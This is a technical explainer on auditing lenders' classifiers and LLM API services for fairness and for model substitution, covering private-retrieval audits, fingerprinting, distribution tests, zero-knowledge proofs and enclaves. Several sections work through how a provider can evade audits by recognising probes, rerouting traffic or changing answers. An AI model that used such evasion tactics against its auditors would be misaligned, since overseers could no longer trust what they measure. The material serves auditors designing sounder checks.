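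Godinot and colleagues measured the retrieval step for tables of different sizes. With a 128-kibibyte table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds and about 8 kibibytes of traffic. With an 8-gibibyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. A regulator could therefore retrieve 400 answers from a million in about half a second. These times exclude preparing the commitment and running the model on every candidate. Running a loan classifier takes little computation, but a language model would have to write a reply to each candidate prompt, which could easily take more computation than all the cryptography.

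According to Godinot and colleagues, the auditor learns nothing beyond the answers in its sample, which matters to a provider that considers its model a trade secret. The retrieval method they chose, de Castro and Lee's scheme, does not guarantee this, because each reply decrypts to a whole column of the table. If the lender's answers fill a table with 45 columns, 400 random retrievals will almost certainly reveal all 2,000 answers.

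The regulator may be able to recover the answers without sending a query. The commitment includes the table multiplied by a public random matrix, and if the table has fewer columns than that matrix, the regulator can find the answers by solving linear equations. The matrix has 1,024 columns in the settings of Henzinger and colleagues. A lender that agreed to disclose 400 answers would then disclose 2,000, although this doesn't help the lender cheat.

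### How many changes the hidden sample requires

The main theorem of Godinot and colleagues is about a provider that changes answers throughout the candidate set because it does not know which ones the auditor will retrieve. Let N_min be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, and δ the risk of failing the fairness test that the provider will accept. The theorem gives:

changes = (gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

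The square root is a safety margin. The gap in a random sample differs from the gap in the whole candidate set, so a provider that only just meets the limit among the candidates will fail the audit about half the time. To pass reliably, it has to reduce the gap further.

Godinot and colleagues describe this as the number of changes that their protocol forces on a provider. Their proof shows only that lowering the gap by the full margin is sufficient for a provider to pass with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not rule out that a provider could lower its gap by less and pass just as often.

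The difference can be large in the lender's case. Suppose the candidate set contains 1,000 applicants from each group, the audit set contains about 200 from each, and the lender accepts a 5% risk of failing. The safety margin is then 0.21. Since the limit is 0.08, the lender would have to reduce its gap to −0.13, which is impossible because the size of a gap cannot be negative. The formula gives 230 changes, although 100 are enough to close the gap. With this limit, the regulator would need nearly 1,400 applications from each group before the lender could meet the theorem's target.

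Calculating the sampling error directly is more useful. With 400 applications drawn at random from 2,000, the gap in the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.044. The table gives approximate results for a lender with a real gap of 0.10 and verification queries with an effectiveness of 0.8. "Undetected" means the lender passes the fairness test and the regulator finds no changed verification answer.

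| Changed answers | Gap left | Passes fairness test | Detected with 5 verification queries | Passes undetected with 5 | Passes undetected with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 400 (known audit set) | 0.08 | 100% | 4% | 96% | 67% |
| None of 2,000 | 0.10 | 33% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 of 2,000 | 0.08 | 50% | 4% | 48% | 33% |
| 50 of 2,000 | 0.05 | 75% | 10% | 68% | 27% |
| 100 of 2,000 | 0 | 93% | 18% | 76% | 12% |

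With five verification queries, hiding the audit set lowers the lender's best chance of cheating successfully from 96% to about 76%. With 50, hiding it lowers the chance from 67% to about a third. Cheating then gains the lender little, because it would pass a third of the time by chance if it answered truthfully. A larger audit set would make such chance passes less likely.

The row with 20 changes shows where the improvement comes from. The lender changes five times as many answers as with a known audit set, but they are the same share of the total, 1%, so the regulator detects them equally often. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large candidate set because the number of changes grows with it. But the chance of detection depends on the share of changed answers, and that barely grows. A candidate set of 20,000 would require about 1,000 changes to close the gap, which is still 5%. (A larger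 set can still represent the lender's customers better.)

Hiding the audit set therefore helps only because the lender needs a safety margin against an unlucky sample. Honest lenders can also get unlucky samples, and one with a real gap of 0.05, well within the limit, would fail this audit about a quarter of the time. A regulator could also make a known audit set harder to cheat on by lowering the limit, since the lender would then have to change a larger share of its answers. Lowering the limit would also fail some honest lenders.

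### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on credit card default data, the COMPAS data, and HateDay, a collection of 81,000 Twitter posts used here for hate speech detection. They trained boosted trees on each dataset, after converting the posts to lists of numbers, so the experiments do not cover a language model that writes answers. The audit set was half the candidate set, and in each case the limit was half the model's real gap. They obtained the detection rates by putting the calculated number of changes into the formula above, without anyone acting as the provider.

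| Dataset and groups compared | Changes, known audit set | Changes, hidden audit set | Detected, known, 50 verification queries | Detected, hidden, 50 verification queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
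| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In most rows, hiding the audit set nearly doubles the detection rate. But the doubling comes from the way the comparison was set up. In all seven cases the limit is smaller than the theorem's safety margin, so its target is out of reach, and Godinot and colleagues assumed instead that the provider would close the gap completely. With a known audit set, the provider only had to close half of it. It therefore changed twice the share of answers when the audit set was hidden, which roughly doubles the detection rate as long as the rate is low. (A tighter version of the theorem in their appendix brings the target within reach for COMPAS and race, but not for the other six.)

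A provider that only wants to pass 80% of the time, the target in these experiments, doesn't have to close the whole gap. For COMPAS and race, a direct calculation of the sampling error shows that it needs at most about 94 changes instead of 156. With 50 verification queries, the regulator would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, which is better than the 68% for a known audit set but well below 90%.

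Detection almost never works for HateDay. The gap is below 0.01, and the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so the provider can close the gap by changing 26 answers out of 36,450. The auditor would need about 5,200 verification queries for a 95% chance of detection.

The auditor can easily fix part of this weakness by taking 25 verification queries from each group. A random set of 50 contains only about four from the smaller group, where the provider makes its changes, so balancing the set raises the detection rate from 2.8% to about 16%. Moving the changes to the larger group would not help the provider, because it would need about 11 times as many there, which is the same share of that group's answers. Godinot and colleagues recommend balanced sampling for the audit set, and it is at least as useful for the verification queries.

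They also suggest asking the provider to label the smaller group first, so that it has to make its last changes in the larger group, where it needs more of them. This would work only against a provider that doesn't plan ahead. A lender usually knows its own approval rates, so it can work out how many answers to change in the smaller group before it labels anyone.

### The provider still knows that it is an audit

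Private retrieval hides which of the 2,000 candidates the regulator checks, but the lender knows that all 2,000 belong to an audit. It can train a fairer model, use it to label the entire candidate set, and keep the old model for its customers. The commitment would be valid and every retrieval would pass the cryptographic check, because these only show that the table hasn't changed. The regulator would also need a proof that the deployed model produced the table.

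Running the model on encrypted inputs would not solve this problem either. The lender could not read the applications, but it would still know they came through the audit channel and could use the fairer model for that channel. The audit therefore depends on verification queries whose answers reflect what customers receive.

These calculations assume an effectiveness of 0.8, which may be far too optimistic. Suppose the regulator submits five applications on the lender's website before the audit, records the decisions, and then includes the same applications among the candidates. The lender can search its records for candidates who have applied before. If it finds exactly five, it will answer those truthfully and lie about the others, which reduces both the effectiveness and the chance of detection to zero.

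Submitting the five applications after the lender has committed to its table is no safer. The lender can compare each new website application with the candidate list and, when it finds a match, give the decision already in the table. The regulator would see no difference between the two channels.

A better plan is to fill the candidate set with the lender's past customers. The lender then has a real decision on record for every candidate, and it cannot tell which customers have shown their letters to the regulator. If the lender changes 100 of 2,000 answers, the regulator has a 95% chance of catching it with letters from 59 randomly chosen customers. If the lender changes only 20, the regulator needs about 300 letters for the same chance.

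The regulator needs fewer letters if it checks the people the lender has to lie about. To shrink the gap, the lender must, in its answers, approve people in group B whom it really refused or refuse people in group A whom it really approved. The candidates include 500 such people in group B and 600 in group A. Letters from 17 randomly chosen people of each kind give at least a 95% chance of detecting 100 changes, however the lender divides them between the groups. But customers who volunteer their letters are not a random sample, and a lender that can guess who complained will answer truthfully about them.

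## Checking that the audited model is still the one in service

A lender that passes an audit in March may be using a different model by June. The regulator could repeat the audit, but measuring the approval gap to within 0.05 takes about 1,500 applications. Checking whether the lender still uses the March model can take far fewer applications.

To check that the lender still uses the audited model, the regulator needs either a working copy of that model or a record of its answers. A copy is far better, because the regulator can send any new application to both the copy and the model in service and compare their answers. If the lender has changed 2.5% of its decisions, which is enough to double a gap of 0.05, about 120 random applications have a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision. A record covers only applications that the lender has already seen, so the lender can store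 its old answers and repeat them.

The reference is also only as reliable as the audit. If the lender gave false answers in March and keeps giving them to the regulator, the comparison will find no change.

### What counts as the same model

In the strictest sense, two models are the same if they have identical parameters (weights). An auditor cannot establish this through queries, since different parameters can produce the same answers. The auditor can test whether two models answer alike or, if the answers vary at random, whether both give each answer with the same probability. But a regulator may care only about the audited property, such as the approval gap, and two models can have the same gap while disagreeing about many applicants.

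A service can match the audited model's fingerprint and still perform differently. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three unofficial resellers of well-known language models in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). A fingerprinting tool identified Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behind all three, as advertised. Yet the model answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own interface.

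A substituted model can also score almost the same as the one it replaces. One reseller sold a model as GPT-4o-mini that looked more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 43% and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 45%, so an auditor who measured only that score would have seen almost no difference.

### Fingerprinting a classifier

A fingerprint is a set of queries with a rule for deciding from the answers whether two models are the same. Researchers have mostly developed fingerprints for companies that suspect a competitor of running a stolen copy of their model. Godinot proposes using them to detect changes to a model after an audit, in which case the regulator would be concerned about a mismatch rather than a match.

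Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, describe every fingerprint for classifiers as a combination of three choices:

- The queries can be random inputs, inputs that the reference model gets wrong, several variants of one input, or inputs with a small change designed to flip the answer.
- The representation is the form in which the answers enter the comparison. It can be the raw answers, or a measure of how similar the model's answers to different inputs are.
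- The decision rule is usually a limit on the distance between the two representations. Some schemes train a second classifier to decide instead. Both need examples of unrelated models to set the limit.

Researchers built about 100 new schemes by mixing parts of four published ones. They also propose a very simple baseline, which picks an input that the reference model gets wrong and checks whether the other model gives the same wrong answer. It relies on mistakes because good models agree on most right answers. The baseline is named after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ.

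An identical model always passes this check. For a different model, let d be the share of all inputs on which the two disagree, e the reference model's error rate and e′ the other model's. Then:

probability that one query reveals the difference ≥ (d − e′) / e

If the reference model and the model in service are each wrong 10% of the time and disagree on 15% of inputs, querying an input that the reference model gets wrong reveals the difference at least half the time, while a random input does so 15% of the time. For a 95% chance of detecting the difference, the auditor needs five such queries instead of 19 random ones. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote over repeated queries, but that would usually miss a change that affects fewer than half of the reference model's mistakes. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, a single mismatch proves that the model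 has changed.

The table shows the share of copied image classifiers that each method recognised with 100 queries, while wrongly identifying at most 5% of unrelated models as copies.

| How the copy was made | Baseline | Best published scheme | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parameters stored with fewer digits | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Some parameters removed | 91% | 94% | 71% |
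| New model trained on the original's scores | 78% | 81% | 46% |
| New model trained on the original's answers | 46% | 59% | 7% |

The baseline nearly matches much more complicated schemes, some of which need thousands of queries. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy. Most of the copying methods in them are now easy for every scheme to detect, and in one benchmark the unrelated models differ so clearly from the original that almost any comparison separates them from the copies.

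A regulator has a harder problem, because it has to tell the lender's March model from its June model. The benchmarks count a copy that has had further training as the same model, and the baseline recognised every such copy. That suits a company looking for stolen copies of its model, but a regulator needs to detect the further training because it could have changed the approval gap.

A lender could also exploit a gap in the baseline. If it starts refusing 50 good applicants in group B whom the March model correctly approved, a regulator that queries only that model's mistakes will never notice. Random applications would reveal the change. Mistakes are also less distinctive in lending, because a loan decision has only one wrong answer, whereas the benchmarks use photographs with 10 to 120 possible labels and so allow many different mistakes.

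### Comparing answers that vary at random

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a different answer doesn't prove that the provider has replaced the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched off this randomness for 100 prompts in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, but the outputs of commercial services still never exactly matched those of their own copy of the same model. The researchers suspect that differences in hardware and software are the cause.

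The auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model and the same number from the service. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Then:

distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

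If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large the distance can get by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate it.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It detected changes much less often when the service only stored parameters with 16 bits instead of 32. It always detected a switch to another model family, and detected a switch between similar Llama models (Meta's open models) about three times in four.

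In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies. They accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, including one that was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company. The test does not show why an endpoint differs, and the cause could be a programming error rather than a cheaper model.

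### Later audits of live services

Cai and colleagues got much worse results from the same kind of test. For smaller models compressed to 8 bits, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near the false-alarm rate of 5%. The detection rate seems to depend heavily on the model and the details of the experiment.

They found better evidence in token probabilities, which some services return with each answer. Even compressing the model changes these probabilities noticeably, though differences in hardware and software also change them slightly. But in March 2025 only seven of the 11 services they listed returned any token probabilities, and a provider can stop returning them at any time. The auditor also needs its own copy of the model for comparison, which it cannot get if the model is proprietary.

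Later methods can work without the provider's probabilities by using the auditor's copy of the model to score the provider's answers. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) rank each of the service's answers among answers from the copy. If the service runs the same model as the copy, every rank is equally likely.

For proprietary models, the usual reference is the developer's own interface. Zhang and colleagues compared 24 endpoints at their three resellers with this reference. Eleven (46%) appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched but were unusually far from the reference. In tests on six endpoints whose models they knew, the fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. If those rates carry over, the tool would wrongly flag fewer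 than one of 24 honest endpoints on average.

Eleven failures are therefore hard to explain by chance, but not all of them look like fraud. In four, the apparent substitute was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to do that, so the tool may have confused related models.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, including some it reliably gets wrong. This is close to the *Anna Karenina* idea. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints, though with so few endpoints the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. On six live platforms, it flagged seven of 28 endpoints. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once the auditor has collected the reference answers.

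The flagged shares of 35%, 46% and 25% show that deviations are common enough to be worth checking for. They should not be read as a trend, because the three studies tested different kinds of service with different methods.

### A small test, run every day

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a test simple enough to work through by hand. They repeatedly ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models choose some options more often than others, and which options they favour differs from model to model.

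Suppose the auditor asked the audited model 1,000 times to choose A, B or C, and today asks the service 50 times.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model, 1,000 answers | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Service today, 50 answers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected today if nothing has changed | 29.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

The expected numbers come from pooling all the answers. Of the 1,050 answers, 620 were A, which is 59%, and 59% of 50 is 29.5. The auditor then adds up the following over both sets of answers and all three letters:

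χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Today's answers contribute 8.9 and the reference answers 0.4, for a total χ² of 9.3. With three options, the probability of a total at least this large by chance is e^(−χ²/2), or 0.9%. An auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% would conclude that something has changed.

Miao and colleagues ask five such questions, 50 times each, and combine the five probabilities with a formula in which very small ones dominate. If the other four probabilities were all 50%, the combined one would be 4.7%, just low enough for an alarm. For the four models in their cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But honest services had only one sixteenth of the weight in that accuracy figure, so a 5% false-alarm rate would lower it by just 0.3 percentage points.

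False alarms matter much more in daily monitoring. At a daily false-alarm rate of 5%, a service that never changes sets off about 18 alarms a year and has a 79% chance of at least one in any 30 days. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the auditor has to lower the daily rate to about 0.014%. In the example, χ² would then have to exceed 17.8, so today's value of 9.3 would not set off an alarm.

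The stricter limit makes real changes harder to detect. If the model now answers A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, a test on 50 answers detects the change about 80% of the time at the old limit but only 18% at the new one. The auditor can ask about 150 times a day to get back to 80%, or keep asking 50 times a day and wait, since 15 days of testing give a 95% chance of at least one alarm. The auditor can also keep the 5% limit and repeat the test with fresh answers after each alarm, in which case two false alarms in a row would happen about once a year.

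### Compressed models and changed instructions

Compressing a model saves the provider money and can be very hard to detect from the model's text output. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of compressed models from that of the originals, and none was right more than 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Compression can have a small or large effect on the audited property. A compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. Compressing the 8-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a set of maths problems from 20% to 15%. An auditor should therefore test the compressed versions it is willing to accept and treat any other version as a change.

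A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by editing the system prompt (the instructions it places before each user's message). Miao and colleagues tried up to 26 changes to the instructions and settings of four models, leaving the models themselves the same. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the tests, but some minor changes made the other three models fail often. With moderate changes, such as a request to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%.

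These are false alarms for a customer who wants to know whether a reseller has swapped the model, but a regulator may need to detect the new instructions. A lender could tell its language model to be stricter with applicants from one postcode, and this might not affect which letter the model picks at random. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash passed every test, even after some of the largest changes in the experiment. A regulator should therefore include prompts from the audited task, such as loan applications. Gao and colleagues' test allows this because it works with any prompts.

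### Routing only some of the traffic

A provider can also send most requests to the audited model and the rest to a cheaper one. If it reroutes a share r of requests, the differences in the distribution of answers shrink to a fraction r of their size, and the number of answers the auditor needs grows with 1/r². With 20% rerouted, the auditor in the example would need about 1,200 answers instead of 50 for the same 80% chance, even with unlimited reference answers. With only 1,000 reference answers, no number of new answers would be enough. Cai and colleagues found in practice that when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, their test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.

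Choosing better questions helps more than collecting extra answers. If the audited model almost always gives a particular answer to a question and the substitute almost never does, each rerouted query stands out, and about 30 queries are usually enough to catch a provider that reroutes 10% of them. This may be why Fang and colleagues could detect 95% of cases with only 15% of queries rerouted, though they simulated the routing. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for models that the auditor can also run itself.

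Miao and colleagues can also estimate the share of requests that are rerouted. In simulations with half the traffic rerouted, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by less than two with 500. They assumed that every request was equally likely to be rerouted. If a provider switches models only at busy times, an auditor who tests only at quiet times will not detect the switch.

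### Providers that recognise the probes

Fifty requests for a random letter look nothing like ordinary use, so a provider could recognise them, send them to the audited model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues warn that specially constructed queries carry this risk. Miao and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

The number of distinct probes matters too, because a provider can build a filter that recognizes a short fixed list. In *One Token Is Enough*, Brückner (2026) fingerprinted 165 models with single-token answers for less than $35 in total. With about 120 queries per check, the method could be set so that the false alarm and miss rates were both 10.6%. It is cheap enough to run often, but its probes come from only ten kinds of task. Fang and colleagues' method can generate new questions for each audit, and these look like harmless trivia.

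The safest probes are prompts that real users might send, from accounts the provider cannot link to the auditor. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit, because that could have changed how the endpoints behaved. The check is harder for a regulator legally required to announce its audits, unless the provider runs its model on hardware that can attest which program produced an answer.

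### Harmless updates

Honest providers often install new software, move to other hardware and retrain their models on recent data. Mei and colleagues therefore compare a service with a range of legitimate ways to run the same model, rather than with a single reference. Their test met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. The drawback is that a dishonest provider can choose whichever deviation lies closest to this range.

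No such range exists for a lender that retrains its model every month. Each new model will disagree with the old one about some applicants, so a regulator that sends enough applications will get an alarm every time. The regulator still doesn't know whether the approval gap has changed, so it should measure the gap again rather than accuse the lender.

Each new version should also be compared with the audited model. An update that changes 0.5% of the lender's decisions can widen the gap by 0.01, which looks harmless if the update is compared only with the previous version. After twelve such updates, the gap could be 0.12 wider than the one the regulator approved.

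## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A lender that recognises a regulator's test queries can pass a statistical test of whether its model has changed. The oblivious audit uses private retrieval to hide which answers the regulator reads, but this does not show which model produced them. With a cryptographic proof, the lender can show that a particular answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. Secure hardware provides similar evidence with much less computation, but the regulator has to trust the manufacturer.

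### How a lender can prove an answer without showing its model

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model without revealing it. Suppose the model approves everyone with a credit score of at least 612. The lender attaches a long random number to 612 and computes the commitment with a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking value. Without the random number, the regulator could hash all 1,000 possible cut-offs and see which one matched. The lender can't switch to 650 later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a random number that would give 650 the same hash. For a larger model, the lender commits to all the parameters.

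The lender attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof lets the regulator verify that the lender used the model it committed to, without learning anything else about the model. An honest lender can always produce a valid proof, and a proof of a false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

To make the proof, the lender's computer turns each step of the calculation into equations. For example, a model may have to divide a by c and round the result to a whole number b. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, check this step with:

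2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

If a = 7 and c = 2, the left side is 16, so b = 4 works with r = 0. A lender that claimed b = 3 would need r = 4, which is too large.

A model can require millions of such equations, and showing them to the regulator would reveal the parameters. The proof system therefore encodes the calculation as a polynomial and tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the random point comes from a set of 10¹⁸ numbers, a false calculation has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. The lender also mixes in random numbers that hide the real values, so the regulator learns only whether the test succeeded.

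The equations use whole numbers, so the lender has to round its model's parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the image classifiers that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained this way. The lender also has to use the rounded model for its customers, or some of their decisions may not match the proofs.

### One audit from start to finish

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, set out the order in which an audit should happen. For the lender, it would go as follows:

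1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The regulator draws a fresh random set of applications and sends it to the lender.
3. The lender runs the committed model on these applications and calculates the parity gap. It then proves that the gap is below the pass mark, without having to disclose the individual decisions.
4. The regulator checks the proof and signs the commitment.
5. When a customer applies, the lender returns a decision with a proof that the model behind the signed commitment made it.

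The order of the first two steps is essential because a lender that knows the test applications before it commits can choose a model that behaves well on them and badly on other applications, and the proof will still be valid. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier systems and found that six were at least partly vulnerable, often because they let the auditor use a public dataset.

With fresh data, the audit is statistically sound. Luck and colleagues calculate that 10,000 test cases are enough to measure a model's error rate to within two percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of being further off. By the same type of bound, measuring the parity gap equally precisely takes about 40,000 applications, half from each group. If the legal limit is 0.05, the regulator can pass lenders whose measured gap is at most 0.07. A lender with a true gap of 0.05 or less will then pass at least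 99.9% of the time, and one with a true gap above 0.09 will fail at least 99.9% of the time.

The lender does see the applications in the second step. The regulator therefore can't use them again for the next version of the model.

### What the main systems prove

With the 2023 system *Confidential-PROFITT*, a company can prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness limit. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, such as whether their income is above a certain amount, and the system limits how much each question can reveal about an applicant's group. The proof takes less than two minutes. In experiments on four datasets, the limit made the trees fairer, but the proof does not establish the gap between groups among the company's customers.

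Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system is more general. The provider commits to its training data and its model, then proves that training on this data produced this model. An auditor can then specify a calculation on the data and the model, and the provider returns the result with a proof. For example, an auditor could check whether a copyrighted picture was in the training data, which usually can't be determined by querying the model alone.

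The computing cost depends mostly on how much of the training the audit has to repeat. To check whether a film recommender was suppressing an item, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the item's rank to within five percentage points for 42 cents, and to within one point for $10.59. Checking group differences on a set of 1,020 training pictures cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it compared two versions of the recommender and had to prove the training of both. The auditor learns the model's architecture, and the proof does not protect against tampering with the training data.

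A customer may care more about her own decision than about averages. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate with a distance, which guarantees that an applicant from any group would get the same decision if their other details are within that distance of hers. A valid certificate is almost worthless if the distance is close to zero, so the customer has to check it. On a German credit dataset, one certificate took about 70 seconds to produce. The method works only for very small neural networks, and Yadav and colleagues did not implement the commitment that would show that everyone gets the same model.

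Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, come closest to what the regulator needs, because they audit the decisions that customers actually received:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the gap is within the limit on a dataset of its own choice.
2. Each customer signs her application, and the lender signs the decision. The customer sends the auditor a hash of both, which reveals neither.
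3. At the time of the audit, the lender commits to its records of all these decisions and proves that the gap across them is within the limit.
4. The auditor picks ν decisions at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model made it and that the record matches the customer's hash.

The lender can choose a flattering dataset in the first step, but it gains little by doing so because the third step uses real customers. The 2025 version of the paper, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, criticises earlier systems for relying on a fixed dataset, since the applicants may change.

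If ε is the part of the gap that the lender hides by falsifying decisions or records, then:

probability of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Suppose the lender's real gap is 0.10 and the limit is 0.05, so it has to hide 0.05 to pass. The auditor has a 95% chance of catching it by checking 119 decisions from each group, whether the lender has 2,000 customers or two million. Franzese and colleagues checked 3,800 decisions from each group in their experiments, which gives the auditor more than a 99% chance of catching a lender that hides only 0.0025. With logistic regression, the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop, and each customer waited about a quarter of a second for an answer.

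Later systems handle larger models or remove the need for real customers. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness measure from the model's parameters and summary figures about the inputs, so the provider has no test set to learn in advance. However, this measure may differ from the gap among real applicants. *AudiFair* uses a cryptographic coin toss to generate test data that neither side can manipulate. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company trained its boosted trees correctly on a committed dataset, which would suit many lenders.

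| System | What the proof establishes | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential-PROFITT* | The training limited what each question reveals about groups | Decision trees | Under 2 minutes |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The model came from the committed data, and a calculation on both gave the stated result | Image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds per image in each training step |
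| Yadav and colleagues | One decision does not depend on the customer's group | Very small neural networks | About 70 seconds per decision |
| Franzese and colleagues | The gap among customers' decisions is within the limit | Logistic regression | About 83 minutes for 7,600 checks |
| *FairZK* | A fairness measure based on the parameters | Neural network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
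| *AudiFair* | The model is fair on jointly generated test data | 100 boosted trees | 42 seconds for 10,000 cases |

Proofs of training can also establish properties that queries cannot measure. Shamsabadi et al. (*Confidential-DPproof*, 2024) trained an image classifier and proved that the training procedure had protected the privacy of the people in the data. This took about 100 hours for a small benchmark dataset. Luck and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the training data, which the provider chooses. They suggest that each person could sign their record, so the provider could prove every record came from a different individual.

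### Proofs for language models

Proofs take much longer for language models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one general-purpose proof system needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It gives 803 seconds for zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024, to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. It multiplies this by 2,000 tokens to get 18 days for a long answer, and concludes that such proofs are impractical for a commercial service.

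That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. But a language model can process a finished text in a single run, so a provider that waits until the answer is complete may need far fewer proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the main operations in one run over 512 tokens. Proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, or about eight times as long for a model 104 times as large.

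Suppose the lender scores applications with a 13-billion-parameter language model, and proving each decision takes 130.6 seconds. Proving the decisions for 100,000 customers one after another would take about five months. If the regulator only needs to check 238 randomly chosen decisions, as in Franzese and colleagues' audit, the proofs take less than nine hours, which is reasonable for an annual audit. An auditor could also combine sampling with any faster proof system that appears later.

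Two other approaches try to make the proofs themselves more efficient. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately, so that many computers can share the work. Its proofs are only about 7 kilobytes per layer for models with fairly narrow layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is faster but provides weaker evidence than a full cryptographic proof, because its security relies on assumptions about how distinguishable the network's internal values are. The provider commits to those values, and the customer checks the ones along one path through the network. This took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model.

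Language models also use random numbers to choose their words. If the provider can pick these numbers, it can run the audited model repeatedly and send the answer it prefers, with a valid proof. Franzese and colleagues prevent this for classifiers by having the provider and the customer generate the random numbers together. A proof for a language model would need a similar rule.

### Secure hardware

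A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. Its memory is encrypted, so the owner of the computer should not be able to see or change what happens inside. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it loaded. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test language models:

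1. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. Its attestation shows that the key belongs to an enclave running that program.
2. The provider encrypts its model with this key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with its test program and test data.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. A new attestation links this result to hashes of the model, the test program and the data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
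4. For customers, an enclave loads the model and checks that its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it.

Unlike the lender in a zero-knowledge audit, the provider never sees the test data, so the auditor can keep the data secret and reuse it as long as the published results don't reveal too much about it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran it in Amazon's enclaves, which used ordinary processors, and had to compress the model to fit.

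| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
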